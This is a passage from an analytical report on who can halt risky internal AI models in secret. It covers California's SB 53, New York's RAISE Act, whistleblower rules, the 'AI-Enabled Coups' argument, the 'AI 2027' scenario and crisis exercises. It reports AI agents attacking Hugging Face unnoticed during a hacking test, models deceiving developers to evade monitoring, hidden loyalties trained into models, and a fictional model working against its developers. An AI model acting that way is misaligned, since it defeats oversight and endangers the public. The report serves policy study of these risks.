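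Two Democrats in Congress responded to the article. Representative Greg Casar said Americans deserved to hear from the employees directly, and Senator Brian Schatz called delaying action until next year "absolutely indefensible," according to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn*.

### Who drops out when a decision is secret

Secrecy excludes outside experts first. In the Fable dispute, a security expert from outside the company could at least read Amazon's report and disagree with officials. But only testers a company invites can examine an internal model, and the company sets their terms.

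Secrecy also removes customers as a check. One of Anthropic's customers sued the government 11 days after the June order, but when a company decides to keep using a risky model internally, nobody outside the company loses anything they can see. Courts then have no case to review, because a plaintiff must know about the decision and show that it caused harm.

Most directors and officials know only what executives tell them. OpenAI's former board learned about skipped safety reviews through screenshots from one executive. A cabinet secretary who held every power discussed so far could not use any of them against a model he did not know existed.

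Some secrecy is justified. If a company announces that its model can break into banks, thieves learn which weights to steal. An early test result may also turn out to be wrong. These are good reasons to withhold prompts, code and security details, but weaker reasons to hide that a company is deciding whether to continue a project, because it can disclose that without explaining how to attack a bank. Anthropic did roughly this in April, when it announced Mythos Preview and said why it would not sell the model to everyone.

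### What California and New York require

Two state laws give some officials access to information that companies otherwise keep internal. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amended version, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, on 27 March 2026 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). Illinois has since enacted a similar law (AEI's *Regulating the Frontier*, 2026).

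California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) and New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) are nearly identical in places. Both define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, and put most duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. A model trained with fewer operations is outside the definition, however capable it is.

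Both laws require a developer to publish a report on a new model's risks when it deploys the model. But "deploy" means making the model available to a third party, so a company that keeps a model internal never has to publish that report. It must instead send a state office a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. A catastrophic risk is roughly a risk that a single incident will cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage.

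| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) |
|---|---|---|
| Who receives reports | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Summaries of internal-use risk | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule set by the company | Every three months, or on a schedule the office agrees to |
| Critical safety incidents | Within 15 days of discovery | Within 72 hours of having good reason to believe one occurred |
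| Incidents with imminent danger to life | Within 24 hours, to a suitable authority | The same |
| Passing internal-use summaries to other agencies | Not expressly provided for | At the office's discretion |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Protection for staff who report | Yes, mainly for safety staff | None in the act |

A summary gives officials the company's conclusion but little of the evidence. METR's researchers spent weeks inside Anthropic and still could not say with confidence that its methods would detect a high risk, so a state employee with only a summary will rarely be able to challenge that conclusion. Neither office can order a company to stop using a model, though New York's can issue regulations that require more reporting. Companies there must also name three people whom officials can contact. Having those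 contacts might have saved time on the afternoon of 12 June.

The definition of an incident is also narrow. Death, injury or catastrophic harm must have occurred, unless a model deceived its developer to get round controls or monitoring in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Deception in an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior" doesn't count. The Hugging Face attack killed nobody, so it could qualify only as deception. The exemption for evaluations probably wouldn't apply, because OpenAI's test was designed to elicit hacking, not deception of OpenAI. But it is debatable whether the agents deceived the company or merely went unnoticed. If the attack did qualify, California's reporting deadline would have been 4 August, two weeks after OpenAI disclosed it.

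In August, OpenAI asked California to require monitoring of models during training and testing, to catch conduct that could get past another organisation's security and expose its confidential information (Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that in September OpenAI still had no formal policy for reporting serious incidents to the public, though it was working on one. The article also reports New York legislator Alex Bores's complaint that OpenAI had tried to weaken or defeat proposals for compulsory outside audits in several states.

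#### Who can safely speak up

SB 53 protects a "covered employee", someone whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A covered employee who has reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the act, or is creating a specific and substantial danger to the public through a catastrophic risk, can report it to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a superior, or a colleague with authority to investigate. If the employee shows that reporting contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway.

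Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to the person who made a report, and share the reports with officers and directors at least every quarter, except those accused in them. Sharing the reports is the most useful part for a board because it gives directors information that the chief executive has not selected. With such a channel, OpenAI's directors might in 2023 have heard about the safety panel from someone other than Murati and Sutskever. But quarterly reports are too slow to help directors respond to an attack that lasts three days.

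California's whistleblower protections may not cover an engineer who designs training runs but has no safety duties, and they do not cover contractors. The California Legislature's analysis lists the removal of contractors among the late changes, along with a cut in the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million and the decision to make internal-use assessments confidential. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, criticises the late amendments for narrowing who qualifies and weakening the safeguards. "Illusion" is too strong for safety staff, who have real remedies, but it is fair for most of the other people who might see a problem. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* notes that New York's final act dropped the whistleblower protections in earlier drafts.

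SB 53 does not list journalists or the public among the protected recipients, so it does nothing to reduce the risk taken by the employees who spoke to Axios. It also would not protect an employee who posted a warning like Jacob Coxon's, which accused Anthropic and OpenAI in September of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence" (Fortune (2026)). Casar wants to hear from staff, but those who speak to him may also lack protection. California's general whistleblower law protects people who testify to a public body about a suspected violation of law, and training a model that frightens its own developers may be legal.

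### Could a small group use secret AI to seize power?

SB 53 leaves lawful federal activity out of its definition of catastrophic risk, and gives way where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with the federal government. A secret government project could therefore escape even these modest duties. This matters for an argument that Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar made in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report from the research group Forethought. In outline, it has five steps:

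1. Anyone who seizes power needs help from many people, including soldiers, officials and technicians. If enough of them refuse, the attempt fails.
2. Sufficiently advanced AI could do much of their work, such as planning, hacking, running weapons and administering a country.
3. That AI might obey only a few people. Leaders could openly give themselves sole command, or someone could secretly train a hidden loyalty into a model that others trust.
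4. A few people might also be the only ones with access to the most capable models, so that nobody else could match or even recognise what they were doing.
5. A head of state, a company's executives or a group of officers could then take power with very little human help.

Secrecy affects the first step most. Suppose each person in a plot has an independent 2% chance of exposing it. A plot that needs 500 people will almost certainly be exposed, while one that needs ten has an 18% chance of exposure. People in real conspiracies watch one another, so their choices are not independent, but replacing most of them with software would still remove most of the people who might object.

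#### Emergency powers as cover

An emergency could hide the early stages of a small group taking control of a powerful model, since each step would look much like a sincere response to danger. Say a president learns, or claims to have learned, that a company's internal model is about to escape. He orders the company to cut off users' access to it and asks competitors to hold back their own models. A few trusted officials take charge of the suspect model to study it. They classify the evidence and, for security reasons, send away most of the staff who understand the system. Those few people now have sole use of the most powerful model in the country. A chief executive could do something similar by restricting a model to a small security team.

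A restriction may be cover for taking power if the people who ordered it keep using the model. A halt that applies to everyone, including them, is poorly suited to that purpose. An expiry date also reduces this risk, as does requiring an outsider to log what the officials ask the model to do. The June order against Anthropic does not fit the pattern, because every customer lost access and the controls ended within weeks. But it ended with Anthropic promising officials early access to future models, so an emergency can leave a government with more access than it had before.

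#### The weakest premise

The argument is most doubtful where it assumes that AI can replace the people who would refuse. No army yet has machines that could have replaced the soldiers South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, sent to the National Assembly when he declared martial law on 3 December 2024. Lawmakers got in and voted 190 to 0 to end martial law, and he gave way within about six hours. When the Constitutional Court removed him the following April, it gave some of the credit for that outcome to citizens who resisted and to soldiers and police who carried out their orders half-heartedly.

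AI has taken over much more of the work inside AI companies, where models already write a great deal of the code. OpenAI's staff reversed Sam Altman's dismissal in 2023 by threatening to resign, because the company could not run without them. As AI does more of their work, such threats will be less effective, whether against a board or against a chief executive who abuses his position. An executive who escapes the control of staff and directors is therefore a more immediate danger than one who takes over a country.

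The plotters would also need the AI to obey them. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *AI-enabled coups* points out that they would have to trust it to seize power for them, and could not easily use other people to keep it under control while it did so. If the employees in November were right that their companies struggle to contain the newest models, that should deter a sensible plotter. An attempt would be less likely to succeed but still dangerous, because a reckless plotter might hand power to the AI instead.

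Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar want developers to train models to refuse to help with a coup, and to have auditors check them for hidden loyalties. They also want several institutions to have access to the most capable systems, so that no single group monopolises them. Their advice on refusals now conflicts with the D.C. Circuit's September ruling on Anthropic. The majority treated it as a kind of manipulation to train a model to refuse tasks the Pentagon considered authorised. A developer could try to avoid the conflict by training models to refuse only unlawful orders, but in a disputed emergency the government's lawyers would say the orders were lawful.

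### A committee vote in "AI 2027"

*AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and four co-authors published in April 2025, is fiction written as a forecast. In the story, an internal model called Agent-4 does most of the research at an invented company, OpenBrain. The company's safety team finds signs that Agent-4 is working against its developers, but no proof. A whistleblower leaks the team's memo to the press. A committee of company leaders and government officials then has to decide whether to carry on with Agent-4 or slow down, while a Chinese competitor is about two months behind.

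The story has two endings, depending on the committee's vote. In one, the committee continues, and AI eventually kills humanity. In the other, the committee restricts Agent-4, brings in outside researchers and builds safer models, but ends up controlling a superintelligence.

The scenario is not evidence of how a real committee would vote, because its authors chose the members, the clues and the consequences. It does illustrate how a secret decision can go wrong even when nobody is plotting. The voters depend on one company for their evidence, and the system under suspicion has been doing much of that company's safety research. The danger that worries Davidson and his co-authors remains even in the happier ending, since the few people who stopped the AI now command its successor.

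### What players do in crisis exercises

Exercises are the nearest thing to an experiment on such decisions. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024), by Ross Gruetzemacher, Shahar Avin and colleagues, describes the longest-running series, drawing on 43 sessions of a game called Intelligence Rising over four years. Players act as the leaders of governments and AI companies. They choose which research to fund and which policies to adopt as AI becomes more powerful, and they can cooperate with competitors or work against them.

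The facilitators saw races between teams make the simulated world less stable. Teams often made international agreements but struggled to keep them robust, and weak cybersecurity and unexpected crises could change the course of a game. Good outcomes nearly always required cooperation between players who had strong reasons to compete. These are the impressions of facilitators who had written the rules that gave players those reasons. Even if all 43 games had been independent and scored by the same standard, a finding that half of them ended badly would have a margin of error of about 15 percentage points either way.

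Kokotajlo and his co-authors also ran about 25 tabletop exercises before publishing *AI 2027*. The exercises and the published scenario share many assumptions, so agreement between them adds little support to either.

RAND, the American research institute, came closer to the question of who would order a stop in the Robot Insurgency scenario, part of its *Infinite Potential* exercises of 2025. Players acted as senior American officials in a White House crisis meeting. They learned of deadly cyberattacks on infrastructure without knowing whether a foreign state, a terrorist group or an AI acting on its own was responsible. They struggled most with attribution, because what they wanted to do depended on who was responsible. Officials might threaten a hostile government, but they would need that government's help to find and switch off a runaway AI on its computers. OpenAI's staff faced a small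 version of this problem in July, when they knew for days that someone had attacked Hugging Face before they realised that their own agents had done it.

#### How far can role-play predict real decisions?

Role-play can predict decisions surprisingly well. Kesten Green tested it in *Forecasting Decisions in Conflict Situations* (2002), using six real conflicts whose outcomes the participants did not know. People who only read a description and guessed what the parties would decide were right 28% of the time, and game theorists were right 37% of the time. When people acted out the roles, 64% of the resulting predictions were correct. Facing an opponent evidently brings out pressures that are hard to imagine from a written summary.

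That result supports using exercises to think about a confrontation between, say, a commerce secretary and a chief executive. It gives weaker support for using them to predict a loss-of-control crisis, because there are no past cases to check the games against. Players also know that their decisions won't get anyone killed or lead to lawsuits or lost careers, and a game that lasts an afternoon doesn't reproduce the exhaustion of a week-long crisis. Experts who study AI risk may be more willing to shut down a project than an official who has never thought about the risk and has an economy to protect.

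Exercises are probably more useful for finding where a decision will get stuck than for predicting what it will be. In 2019 the US health department ran Crimson Contagion, a series of exercises simulating a flu pandemic that began in China. Participants were confused about which federal agency was in charge. The government had the same trouble in early 2020, when it moved leadership of the coronavirus response from one agency to another. An AI exercise that reveals confusion about who can sign a stop order is useful, even if academics play the officials.

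Most crisis games are also biased because the crisis in the scenario is real. Players who know the exercise is about runaway AI will reasonably assume that the AI has run away, so organisers can measure how often players miss an emergency but not how often they would act on a false alarm. Organisers could easily fix this by making the warning false in some sessions without telling players which. They could also give some groups only the developer's briefing, and others a second team's test results, to find out how much secrecy changes the decision.
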